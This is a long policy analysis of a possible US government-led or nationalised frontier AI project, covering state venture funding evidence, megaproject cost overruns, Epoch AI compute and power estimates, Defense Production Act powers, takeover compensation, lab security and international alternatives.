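China's government funds resemble venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies and hope that a few will grow enormously. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, traced the investments of 1,863 such funds through up to four layers of intermediaries. The funds had invested $912 billion by mid-2023, and about 23% of it, or roughly $210 billion, went to AI firms. However, the study used a very broad definition of an AI firm, which covers 1.4 million companies in the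 official register.

Chinese government venture capital funds tended to choose AI firms that had produced less software than the ones private investors chose, but those firms then increased their output faster. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, 71% of the AI firms that had both kinds of investor received government money first. Private investors were particularly likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares directly, which suggests that they valued the official endorsement as well as the money.

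This work is descriptive and has no comparison like the one between data-rich and data-scarce contracts. A firm with one product doubles its output by adding one more, so weak firms can easily show high growth rates. Local officials may also know which firms are about to do well, or which will soon receive government orders. DeepSeek does not fit the pattern, because its private money came first.

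Direct subsidies look worse. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) studied subsidies paid between 2007 and 2018 to companies listed on China's stock markets. It estimated each firm's productivity, meaning how much it produced from a given amount of labour and capital. Subsidies tended to go to less productive firms, and firms that received more had slower productivity growth afterwards. That was true even of subsidies for research or new equipment. Subsidised firms did employ more people, which may have been what many officials wanted.

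Officials may also have chosen to support firms that were already in decline, which could explain part of this. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the Chinese state is good at picking firms that will succeed.

In both studies, government money often goes to weaker firms. The results afterwards differ, perhaps because a start-up that is short of cash can do more with the money than an established company. An investor also has reason to care whether the firm grows, while an official giving a grant may care more about jobs. But one study counts software and the other measures productivity, and neither shows that more money for a leading AI lab would make its models better.

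### Why large projects run over

A government-led AI megaproject would also have to be built, and large construction and technology projects have a poor record. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 of them. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that only 8.5% met both their cost and time targets, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The average overrun varies greatly by type of project.

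| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Rail | 39% |
| Defence | 53% |
| Aerospace | 60% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |

Some projects went much further over budget than the averages suggest. About 18% of information technology projects overran their budgets by at least half, and the average overrun among those was 447%.

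Flyvbjerg gives two main reasons. Planners are too optimistic because they imagine their own project going well instead of checking how similar ones turned out. They also have an incentive to understate the cost, since the project with the lowest estimate is the most likely to win approval. Long projects do worse because prices, politics or technology have more time to change, and one-off designs do worse because there is no earlier version to learn from.

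The overrun figures depend on which estimate one treats as the original. The engineering researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui criticised Flyvbjerg's earlier work on transport partly for this reason, since early estimates are rough and a project's scope often changes before construction begins. A project that goes over budget is not necessarily a failure. The atomic bomb cost far more than Bush first guessed, yet hardly anyone in the government thought afterwards that the project should have stopped at its original budget.

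The best objection to applying these figures to AI is that a data centre resembles a solar farm more than a nuclear plant. It consists of many identical racks of chips in similar halls, so a builder can correct a mistake before repeating it, and can switch on the first hall while finishing the last. The rapid growth of Elon Musk's Colossus 2 site supports this comparison. Flyvbjerg would probably agree, since he advises assembling large projects from small, repeated parts.

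That argument is convincing for the data halls and the chips, but less so for new power stations and grid connections. Training a new kind of model is closer to an information technology project, where the worst overruns are very large. A government might also lose some of the advantage by demanding a special design for security. Public tenders can delay a project before construction starts, as they have with Europe's gigafactories.

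Delay would probably do more harm than cost overruns. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014) found that large dams took 44% longer than planned on average. A three-year AI project that overran by the same proportion would finish about 16 months late. The compute needed to match the frontier would increase almost sevenfold in that time if it kept growing at its recent rate of 4.3-fold a year.

### From growth to the frontier

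Most of these studies measure how much a region or firm grew, not who reached a technical frontier first. Apollo beat the Soviet Union to the Moon but did little for American productivity. Whalley argues that people should judge such a programme by how much they value completing the mission. Someone who wants a state AI project for national security can accept Apollo's disappointing figures and still support the project, but those figures weaken a politician's promise that it will pay for itself through wider growth.

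The sizes of the effects do not transfer well to frontier AI either. South Korea's policy doubled the output of the industries it supported relative to the rest of its manufacturing, which is a great success to economists, but a lab that doubled its compute would gain less than six months on the frontier. The effects also come too slowly for a government hoping to overtake OpenAI. The growth around OSRD's laboratories took off in the 1950s, years after the agency had closed.

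These comparisons are also harder to apply to a very large project, because they need a group that did not receive support and work best when the supported firms are too few to affect the others. A project that bought a large share of the world's AI chips would leave fewer for everyone else. Lane found no sign that South Korea's drive reduced investment in other industries, but a government can expand credit much faster than TSMC can expand chip production. The state would also be hiring from a small pool of experienced researchers, so private labs would lose some of what it gained.

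The finding about data seems the most useful for AI policy, because sharing data doesn't use it up. A police force can give the same video to several firms, but two labs can't use the same chip at the same time. The finding applies best to records that have no private substitute, such as medical scans or the archives that South Korea's contest opened to its teams. The leading labs already have most of the public web, so another collection of ordinary text would help them less.

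The police got better software, and the firms got new commercial products, without the state owning the firms. This is some evidence that a government can steer an AI industry by buying from it. None of these studies examines a government that took over a technological leader, so they don't show whether the leader would keep its lead.

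## What an American AI project would need in money, chips and power

Calls for a government-led AI megaproject in the United States mostly date from 2024 and 2025. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that superintelligence could well arrive before the end of the decade because compute and algorithms were improving so quickly. He expected some kind of government project by 2027 or 2028. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made an AI Manhattan Project its top recommendation to Congress. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, so the government would buy from industry, as NASA did.

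A longer proposal, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), followed in April 2025. It drew on interviews with over 100 specialists, from lab researchers to former special forces operators, to work out how a national project might run and how it could fail. Harris and Harris worry most about theft, because they think China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab and that the United States has no real lead until it secures those labs.

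### Epoch AI's calculation

In July 2025 Berg and Ho of Epoch AI estimated how large a model such a project could train. They assumed that the government would bring private companies' AI resources together and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks. They took political support for granted, and were neither recommending a project nor predicting one. With the larger of the two budgets, the sum goes like this:

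1. At its peak, NASA received about 0.8% of GDP, which would be $244 billion a year today. If a fifth of that goes on things other than hardware, $195 billion is left for chips and the equipment around them.
2. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second for each dollar it costs. It performs just under 10^15 in total, which implies a price of about $45,000, so $195 billion buys 4.3 million of them.
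3. Chips give 30% more performance per dollar each year. The same money therefore buys the equivalent of 5.6 million H100s in the second year and 7.3 million in the third, for a total of 17.3 million.
4. In training, a chip reaches perhaps 40% of its top speed, but it runs twice as fast if it uses less precise numbers. Over 100 days, each H100 can do about 6.8 × 10^21 operations.
5. Multiplying the results of the last two steps gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

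That was about 300 times the compute used to train Grok 3, then the largest known training run. Berg and Ho thought that much compute would put the project about two years ahead of the existing trend.

Their second method starts from the chips companies were already buying. The United States had about $99 billion worth of AI hardware in mid-2025 and, if the trend continued, would add around $230 billion a year. If the government pooled most of this, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Berg and Ho say these could do about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. With the speed and precision assumed in the first method, the total is closer to 1.8 × 10^29, which is nearer to their headline claim of 2 × 10^29.

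The power estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. Berg and Ho conclude that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, a little more than the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. They multiply the chips' power needs by the same 40% they apply to the chips' speed. But a chip that is idle until data arrives still draws a good deal of electricity, and a data centre needs enough capacity for peak demand. Without the 40% factor, the estimate would be 18.5 gigawatts.

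Other figures support the higher number. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that 15 million H100 equivalents need over 10 gigawatts. At that rate, 27 million would need at least 18 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now the largest AI data centre, has the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s and 1,246 megawatts for its computers. At that ratio, 27 million would need about 23 gigawatts.

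### The same sum in late 2026

Chips have become much better value since July 2025. In the last quarter of that year, the latest in Epoch AI's price data, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought 2.33 times as much computing as a dollar spent on an H100. If servers and networking became cheaper in the same proportion, the Apollo-sized budget would now buy 40 million H100 equivalents over three years. The long-run trend of 49% a year would raise that number by another half by late 2026, but it seems safer to leave this increase out because memory has been scarce and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026.

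A real data centre suggests a less generous figure. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for computing power equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. The campus uses Amazon's own chips, so it is only a rough guide to the cost with Nvidia's, but it does show that much of the money goes on things other than chips.

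| | Berg and Ho, July 2025 | Updated chip prices | Cost of a real site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost per H100 equivalent in the first year | $56,000 | $24,000 | $50,000 |
| H100 equivalents after three years | 17 million | 40 million | 19 million |
| FLOP in a 100-day run | 1.2 × 10^29 | 2.8 × 10^29 | 1.3 × 10^29 |
| Largest known run at the time | Grok 3, 4 × 10^26 | GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10^26 | GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10^26 |
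| Multiple of that run | 300 | 290 | 140 |

Even with the favourable prices, the project's advantage over the largest known training run has not increased in 17 months, because the largest runs have grown about as fast as the chips have improved.

The two-year lead has probably disappeared too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, companies would reach 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP in autumn 2029 and 2.8 × 10^29 in spring 2030. A project that spent its money from 2027 to 2029 and then trained for 100 days would also finish in spring 2030. If private growth slowed to threefold a year, the project would be 1 to 1.5 years ahead.

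Both versions of the calculation also assume that the project uses every chip it owns for a single training run, which no lab does. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, these could have done 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, nearly 13 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra's training run. OpenAI uses the rest of its computing power to run experiments and serve customers. If the government project put the same share of its chips into its largest run as OpenAI does, that run would be about 23 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Companies would reach that size in 2028 if the trend continues.

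An American AI project could do without customers, but it would still need to run experiments. Berg and Ho acknowledge that scaling up requires trial runs that must be done in sequence. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks this was because OpenAI lacked the time and the experimental compute needed for a larger training run.

The updated project would need far more power than Berg and Ho expected. If chips keep becoming about 40% more energy-efficient each year, 40 million H100 equivalents would need roughly 24 gigawatts for the computers alone, and 19 million would need 11 or 12. The 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts in total. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest planned sites will together have about 9 gigawatts by 2028.

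### Companies already outspend Apollo

In October 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together they planned to spend up to about $740 billion, slightly more than Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized project would spend in three years.

This exaggerates the difference, since the companies spend the money worldwide and some of it pays for warehouses and ordinary servers. American investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking is a better comparison. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts it at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. It was 0.7% before the AI boom. The boom has added nearly as large a share of GDP as all of NASA cost at its peak.

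The companies don't spend this money on one model, though. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a project with $244 billion a year would still be much better funded than any single lab. But it would have trouble getting enough chips. Worldwide capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the project would try to add about a quarter to that. Chip production grows only as fast as its slowest part, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and in late 2025 that was probably high-bandwidth memory. A government that suddenly offered another $244 billion would mostly raise prices and take chips from other buyers.

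Public money would matter more if private money ran out. Capital expenditure by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Financing does not seem to be an immediate obstacle for the leading labs, but it could become one. OpenAI and Anthropic have quadrupled their compute each year partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that once they have most of it, continuing at that pace would require the world to more than double its AI capital expenditure every year. If that spending started at $1 trillion, an Apollo-sized budget would cover less than a quarter of the first year's increase and could delay a slowdown by a few months at most.

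### What pooling would gain, and who would lose

A government, unlike any company, could put the country's AI chips under a single organisation. Berg and Ho think their estimated four- to fivefold gain from pooling would move the frontier forward by about a year. They say little about how they arrived at that estimate, but newer data make it possible to check it.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-equipped American developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and xAI 0.62 million. The total is 6.1 million, or 3.5 times OpenAI's amount. The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google and Meta, which use many of their chips for other things.

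So pooling the five labs falls a little short of Berg and Ho's range of four to five times OpenAI's compute. To reach it, the government would need another 0.9 to 2.6 million H100 equivalents from outside the labs. About 16 million were probably in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. If 72% of them were in the United States, the same share as for deliveries since 2022, pooling everything in the country would give 6.6 times OpenAI's compute. Berg and Ho's estimate is therefore plausible, but only if the project takes chips from companies that aren't involved in frontier AI.

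The government would have to deal with only a few chip owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and Google alone has about a quarter. But these companies rent out many of their chips or use them to run existing products. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses a large part of its compute to choose what people see on Instagram. Other chips run open-weight models for smaller companies or are used for biology and robotics. If the government diverted these chips, few people would mind a slightly worse Instagram feed, but a start-up that lost its cloud contract could go bankrupt.

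Taking all of the labs' chips would also affect their customers. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served its roughly one billion users. The project could leave that half alone and pool only the chips used for research and training. If the other labs divide their compute in a similar way, the project would still have 3.5 times OpenAI's research compute. This would be much better than taking everything, because customers' payments help to fund the next generation of chips.

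Either way, pooling gives a one-time gain. At fivefold growth a year, a factor of 3.5 equals about nine months of growth, and a factor of five equals a year. The chips also differ, since Google uses its own TPUs, Amazon its Trainium chips, and most others Nvidia's. Engineers would have to adapt the training software to each kind and link sites hundreds of miles apart before they could use the whole pool for one model, which would take up some of the time gained.

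### Faster power and better security

The government could help more with electricity, where the main obstacle is time. Berg and Ho estimate that the gas plants for a 7.4-gigawatt project would cost about $8 billion, and even four times that is less than 5% of the three-year budget. But power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build. Berg and Ho suggest that the government could put the project's orders first in the queue, or divert electricity from existing plants near sites such as Abilene, Texas.

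They also point to 8.8 gigawatts of new gas capacity planned for 2027. That would have covered their own estimate, but it is well below the corrected figures, and operators of other data centres expect to use much of it. The government would do better to speed up permits and grid connections for everyone. Epoch AI finds that companies can already build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so a shorter wait for power would help them whether or not there is a national project.

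The case for state involvement in security is stronger, because a company that spends heavily on security can lose ground to competitors that don't. Harris and Harris cite a researcher who said their lab had a running joke that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. Much of their evidence is anonymous and some is redacted, so outsiders can't check how bad the problem is. It is easier to assess their more specific claims that data centres depend on components made in China and that many of the labs' researchers are Chinese citizens.

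Security also conflicts with the other two aims. Harris and Harris argue that it can't be added later, and that the project needs a new data centre designed for security from the start. Pooling saves time because it uses existing data centres, with their present staff and components. A government could use those sites for most research and build one highly secure site for the most dangerous work, but a thief might learn enough from the research at the existing sites. Harris and Harris also say that replacing the Chinese components would take years. They recommend some steps the government could take without a full national project, and these look like the more sensible place to start.

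### The Genesis Mission

The existing federal AI programme is much smaller than a project to build frontier AI would be, and it has a different purpose. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website, describes it as an "SI-for-Science" initiative (SI is the administration's abbreviation for Super Intelligence). It brings together 15 federal agencies, led by the Energy Department, with universities, companies and the national laboratories. The aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

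In July 2026 federal agencies committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and the organisers chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). Huxiu's *美国启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese commentary, counts 168 projects led by universities, 87 by national laboratories and 19 by companies. The projects cover subjects such as fusion, new materials and quantum computing. One will spend $60 million on using AI to make nuclear facilities safer and cheaper (ANI, *US DOE Unveils 278 AI-Driven Science Projects Under Genesis Mission*, 2026). New awards in October brought the first-year total to 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

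Private companies supply much of the AI for the Genesis Mission. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). That is nearly half the federal commitment, though the companies presumably value the credits at their own prices. The contribution is also a cheap way for them to get thousands of scientists used to their products.

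The government pays for most of the Genesis Mission and sets its goal, which is to produce scientific results. Huxiu's commentary likewise says the mission is not about training a bigger chatbot. The executive order provides for training models on federal scientific data, but these are specialised tools, not rivals to Claude or GPT. The mission is therefore not a government-led AI megaproject, although its supporters compare it to the Manhattan Project. Its main risk is common in research funding. Some scientists quoted in the Huxiu commentary worry that quickly dropping weak projects, as a venture capitalist would, may hurt long-term basic research.

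The budget alone would not have ruled out training a large model. At $50,000 each, $5 billion would buy the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, enough to match the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra in about four and a half months. But that would leave no money for researchers or electricity, and no spare chips for experiments. Berg and Ho note that building a cluster of that size in 16 months would normally be impressive, although Elon Musk's company once did it in four. If the government took 16 months and then trained its model, the largest private training runs would be about 15 times bigger by the time it finished.

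## Taking over the laboratories, and the alternatives

The quickest way to pool America's AI chips and researchers would be to take over the companies that have them. No federal law clearly lets the president do that alone, although one law gives him a good deal of power over what the companies do.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other work. The Defense Department issues about 300,000 of these priority orders a year, according to Marine Corps University's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. An AI lab that received one and was short of computing power would have to serve the government first. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, considers this authority well established.

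Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract it doesn't want, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War but has rarely used the allocation power since. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the government might use this power to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would end the labs' main activity without changing who owns them. She adds that experts disagree about whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

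The Act has limits. Before controlling how a material reaches the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). AI chips would probably qualify. Regulations also let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

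A lot therefore depends on what counts as a new product. Rozenshtein applies this question to the Pentagon's threat to use the Act against Anthropic. If the government wanted Claude without the contractual bans, it could argue that this was the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't sell that service to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government. An order to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and forcing a company to train values it rejects into a model might violate the company's freedom of speech.

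Disobeying a valid order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a lab to comply under protest and ask a court to block the order within days. But the threat of an order may be enough to change a company's behaviour.

Most of the Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. A stopgap budget moved the date from 30 September (the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The budget became law in early September after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House (GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). A House bill, approved 41–0 in committee, would extend the Act to 2031 but restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The restriction is weaker than it sounds, because the president declares national emergencies himself and dozens are already in force.

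### The steel mills

None of these orders would give the government ownership of a lab. The original Act of 1950 included a power to requisition some kinds of property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

In April 1952, with a strike about to stop steel production during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. He claimed that the presidency itself gave him this power, rather than relying on the Defense Production Act. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote that such a seizure needed authority from Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman had neither. Congress had considered and rejected a similar power five years earlier. In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power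 is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. A president who seized an AI lab by decree would face a similar problem.

Congress could pass a law to authorise a takeover. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a 1916 law, and the government returned them in 1920. After the takeover, Congress promised the owners rent based on their average income over three years. The same formula would give OpenAI's owners nothing, because the company loses money, and a court would be unlikely to consider that fair.

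### What the owners would be owed

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for a permanent takeover, which usually means the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. OpenAI's latest funding round values it at about $1.26 trillion, including the new money. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, a figure that is surely out of date. Buying both companies would cost about $2.5 trillion if Anthropic is now worth as much as OpenAI, or about $1.6 trillion at its February valuation.

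That is 2 to 3.5 times what an Apollo-sized AI project would spend in three years. If the government borrowed the money at 4.5%, it would pay $74–113 billion a year in interest alone, and the purchase would not add any chips. The government would also take on OpenAI's large commitments to pay for chips and data centres. Google's and Meta's labs have no market price of their own, so the government would have to argue with the parent companies about what each lab is worth.

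The government would get valuable companies for its money, but the price would include their future earnings from customers, and a project working only for the state would give up most of those earnings.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and proposes using the Defense Production Act to take it from its owners without paying them. The Constitution does not allow the government to take the companies without compensation, and the Act does not transfer ownership. A government could try to lower the labs' value first by overwhelming them with orders, but courts are supposed to ignore any loss of value caused by the planned takeover itself.

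In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the technologists Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make the more practical proposal of waiting to nationalize the labs until the markets turn against them. They want models aligned with democratic values instead of corporate profits. A failing lab would cost much less than a successful one and might need public money anyway, as the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did in 2008. But the government can't choose when the markets will turn, so the plan is of little use to anyone who wants a national project by a particular date.

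### Secrecy orders and new bills

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security. Thousands of these orders are in force. They would not give the government much control over frontier AI, because they apply only to patent applications and labs mostly keep their training methods as trade secrets. Export controls give the government more power, as the order that took Fable 5 offline showed.

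Congress has shown some interest in stronger powers. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released a draft of nearly 300 pages called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) says the draft would direct the Energy Department to study nationalisation, and argues that its core provisions would do lasting damage to American technology. The Cairo Review quotes the draft's reference to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and interprets it as contingency planning. A supporter quoted in *What They Are Saying*, published by Blackburn's office, emphasises other parts, such as Energy Department tests of the most advanced systems and a permanent legal basis for CAISI. A study would not give anyone the power to seize a company, though it might make a later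 law easier to write.

Anthropic is promoting a bill of its own. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, reports that the bill would let regulators block a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause $1 billion of damage. He unfairly takes this to mean that Anthropic would permit up to 50 casualties, but a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. Still, a threshold that high would prevent regulators from stopping many dangerous products in advance.

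### Keeping the researchers

The government could buy a lab's shares but could not force its staff to stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. A takeover could make resignations more likely, because many employees own shares and fair compensation would make them rich just when the government most needed them to keep working.

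Some staff would stay for patriotic reasons, especially in a crisis. Others already object to what the labs are doing. Ackerman cites Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A government project that raced even faster would be unlikely to win back someone with that view.

Foreign researchers are a bigger problem because, with narrow exceptions, only American citizens can get a security clearance. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but a project that excluded the rest would lose a large part of its staff. Clearing those who remained would take months.

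The Manhattan Project handled this by making exceptions. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen, and formally an enemy alien, while he was designing the first reactor. The policy also let in Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team and passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. But Theodore Hall, who was born in New York, passed the design to the Soviets too. Citizenship is a crude test of loyalty, and an AI project would do better to judge people individually, even if that takes longer.

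Pay is an easier problem. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, a small fraction of what leading AI researchers earn, but contractors run most of the national laboratories and can pay more. Hiring 1,000 researchers at $5 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, about 2% of an Apollo-sized budget, so the obstacle would be justifying the salaries to Congress.

### What secrecy costs and what it protects

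The main benefit supporters expect from a state project is better security, which the labs do need. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a lab could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that stopping a foreign state may be impossible without government help.

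Government help does not require government ownership. Publicly traded defence companies build secret aircraft with security-cleared staff at guarded sites. Government ownership does not guarantee security either. The NSA, which tests American AI models for dangerous hacking abilities, had some of its own hacking tools stolen, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them in 2016 and 2017. Criminals and foreign states soon used some of the tools.

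Strict secrecy also slows research. Groves limited what each Manhattan Project worker could know, which made spying harder but kept people from spotting one another's mistakes. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion among the scientists because he thought the work depended on it. An AI project under full military secrecy would lose contact with outside researchers and with the millions of customers whose use shows a lab where its model fails.

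If all this made the project 25% slower, it would lose nine months over three years, about as much as it would gain by pooling the compute of the five best-equipped American developers. The 25% figure is only a guess, but even a modest slowdown could cancel the benefit.

The losses would be smaller if the government secured only the finished weights and the most important training methods, which thieves most want. Most researchers could then work as they do now. Congress could also protect the labs from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security. The Defense Production Act already allows companies to make voluntary agreements for defence purposes, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the section allowing them among the few that do not expire.

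### Should there be one project?

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke think soft nationalisation is much more likely than a takeover. They argued in 2024 that officials would fear damaging America's lead, that the labs were closely tied to some of the world's largest companies, and that Washington could get most of what it wanted with milder measures. These could include inspectors permanently stationed in the labs, government approval of large customers, and seats on company boards. Their forecast has held up well so far, but it is also fairly safe, since almost any new rule counts as a step towards soft nationalisation.

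Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that it "might be better if building AGI [artificial general intelligence] were a government project". He has also said that nationalisation does not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism.

Adam Thierer opposes both hard and soft nationalisation, and counts even profit-sharing partnerships as soft nationalisation. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that industries discover which ideas work through competition, and that officials who own AI companies will end up choosing the winners. He also worries about free speech. David Sacks warned against nationalisation in June (Ma, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, 2026).

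Thierer's point about competition is convincing because nobody can predict the next advance in AI. His concern about speech seems just as important, because a government that owned the main chatbots could influence what hundreds of millions of people read about it. But the general regulations and taxes he prefers would not protect a lab from Chinese spies, or help much if a single company gained a dangerous lead.

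That last possibility is the best argument for nationalisation. Ackerman notes that an Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, while outsiders can't see into the labs to judge for themselves. It is reasonable to think that nobody should expose the public to such a risk for private gain. The left is divided on whether public ownership would help. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further than Senator Sanders's half share, while Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that AI exists to cheapen labour and that changing the owner would not alter this.

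In 2024, Rose Hadshar and her co-authors at Forethought, a research organisation, concluded that a single Western AI project would probably be worse than several, though they were far from certain. A single project would end the race between Western labs but might intensify the one with China. It could concentrate its security staff in one place, but it would also be a more attractive target. Their deciding concern was the concentration of power, since whoever controlled the only project would have no domestic rival with comparable AI.

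Supporters can answer that presidents, unlike chief executives, face elections and courts. These constrain most government programmes, but they constrain secret ones less, as the Manhattan Project showed. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no side on whether to have a project, suggests ways to restrain one. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject new training runs. Staff could trigger an emergency pause, and researchers who disagreed with their managers would have a protected channel for raising concerns. These measures would help, but mostly if the president could not replace the board at will.

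Katzke and Gideon Futerman object to the race itself in *The Manhattan Trap*, published around the start of 2025. They argue that a race becomes more dangerous as the case for it gets stronger. Advocates of a race believe superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have reason to attack or sabotage it before it finished. A race would also leave less time to make the system controllable, and if the project succeeded, a small group would hold power that no democratic institution could check.

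The argument works well against a public sprint for dominance, but less well against someone who expects China to build superintelligence whatever the United States does. Katzke and Futerman reply that both countries would prefer mutual restraint if each could trust the other, so the task is to build that trust. That requires some way to detect a secret training run, and nobody has yet shown that such a method would work between rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national project to develop the technology for this, including controls built into chips. That work seems a good use of public money even without the rest of the project.

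### Two international alternatives

A project could also belong to several countries. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, later absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. The other common proposal is a "CERN for AI", a jointly run public laboratory named after the European particle physics centre near Geneva.

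| | Allied partnership | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Governments and companies; hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 | Mainly governments; €30–35 billion over three years in one European plan |
| Speed | Can start with existing labs | Must recruit staff and build most of its facilities |
| Chips | American designs, with access as a reward for joining | Mostly American designs, bought in competition with private labs |
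| Who decides | Mainly Washington, after bargaining with allies and companies | Member governments, by vote |

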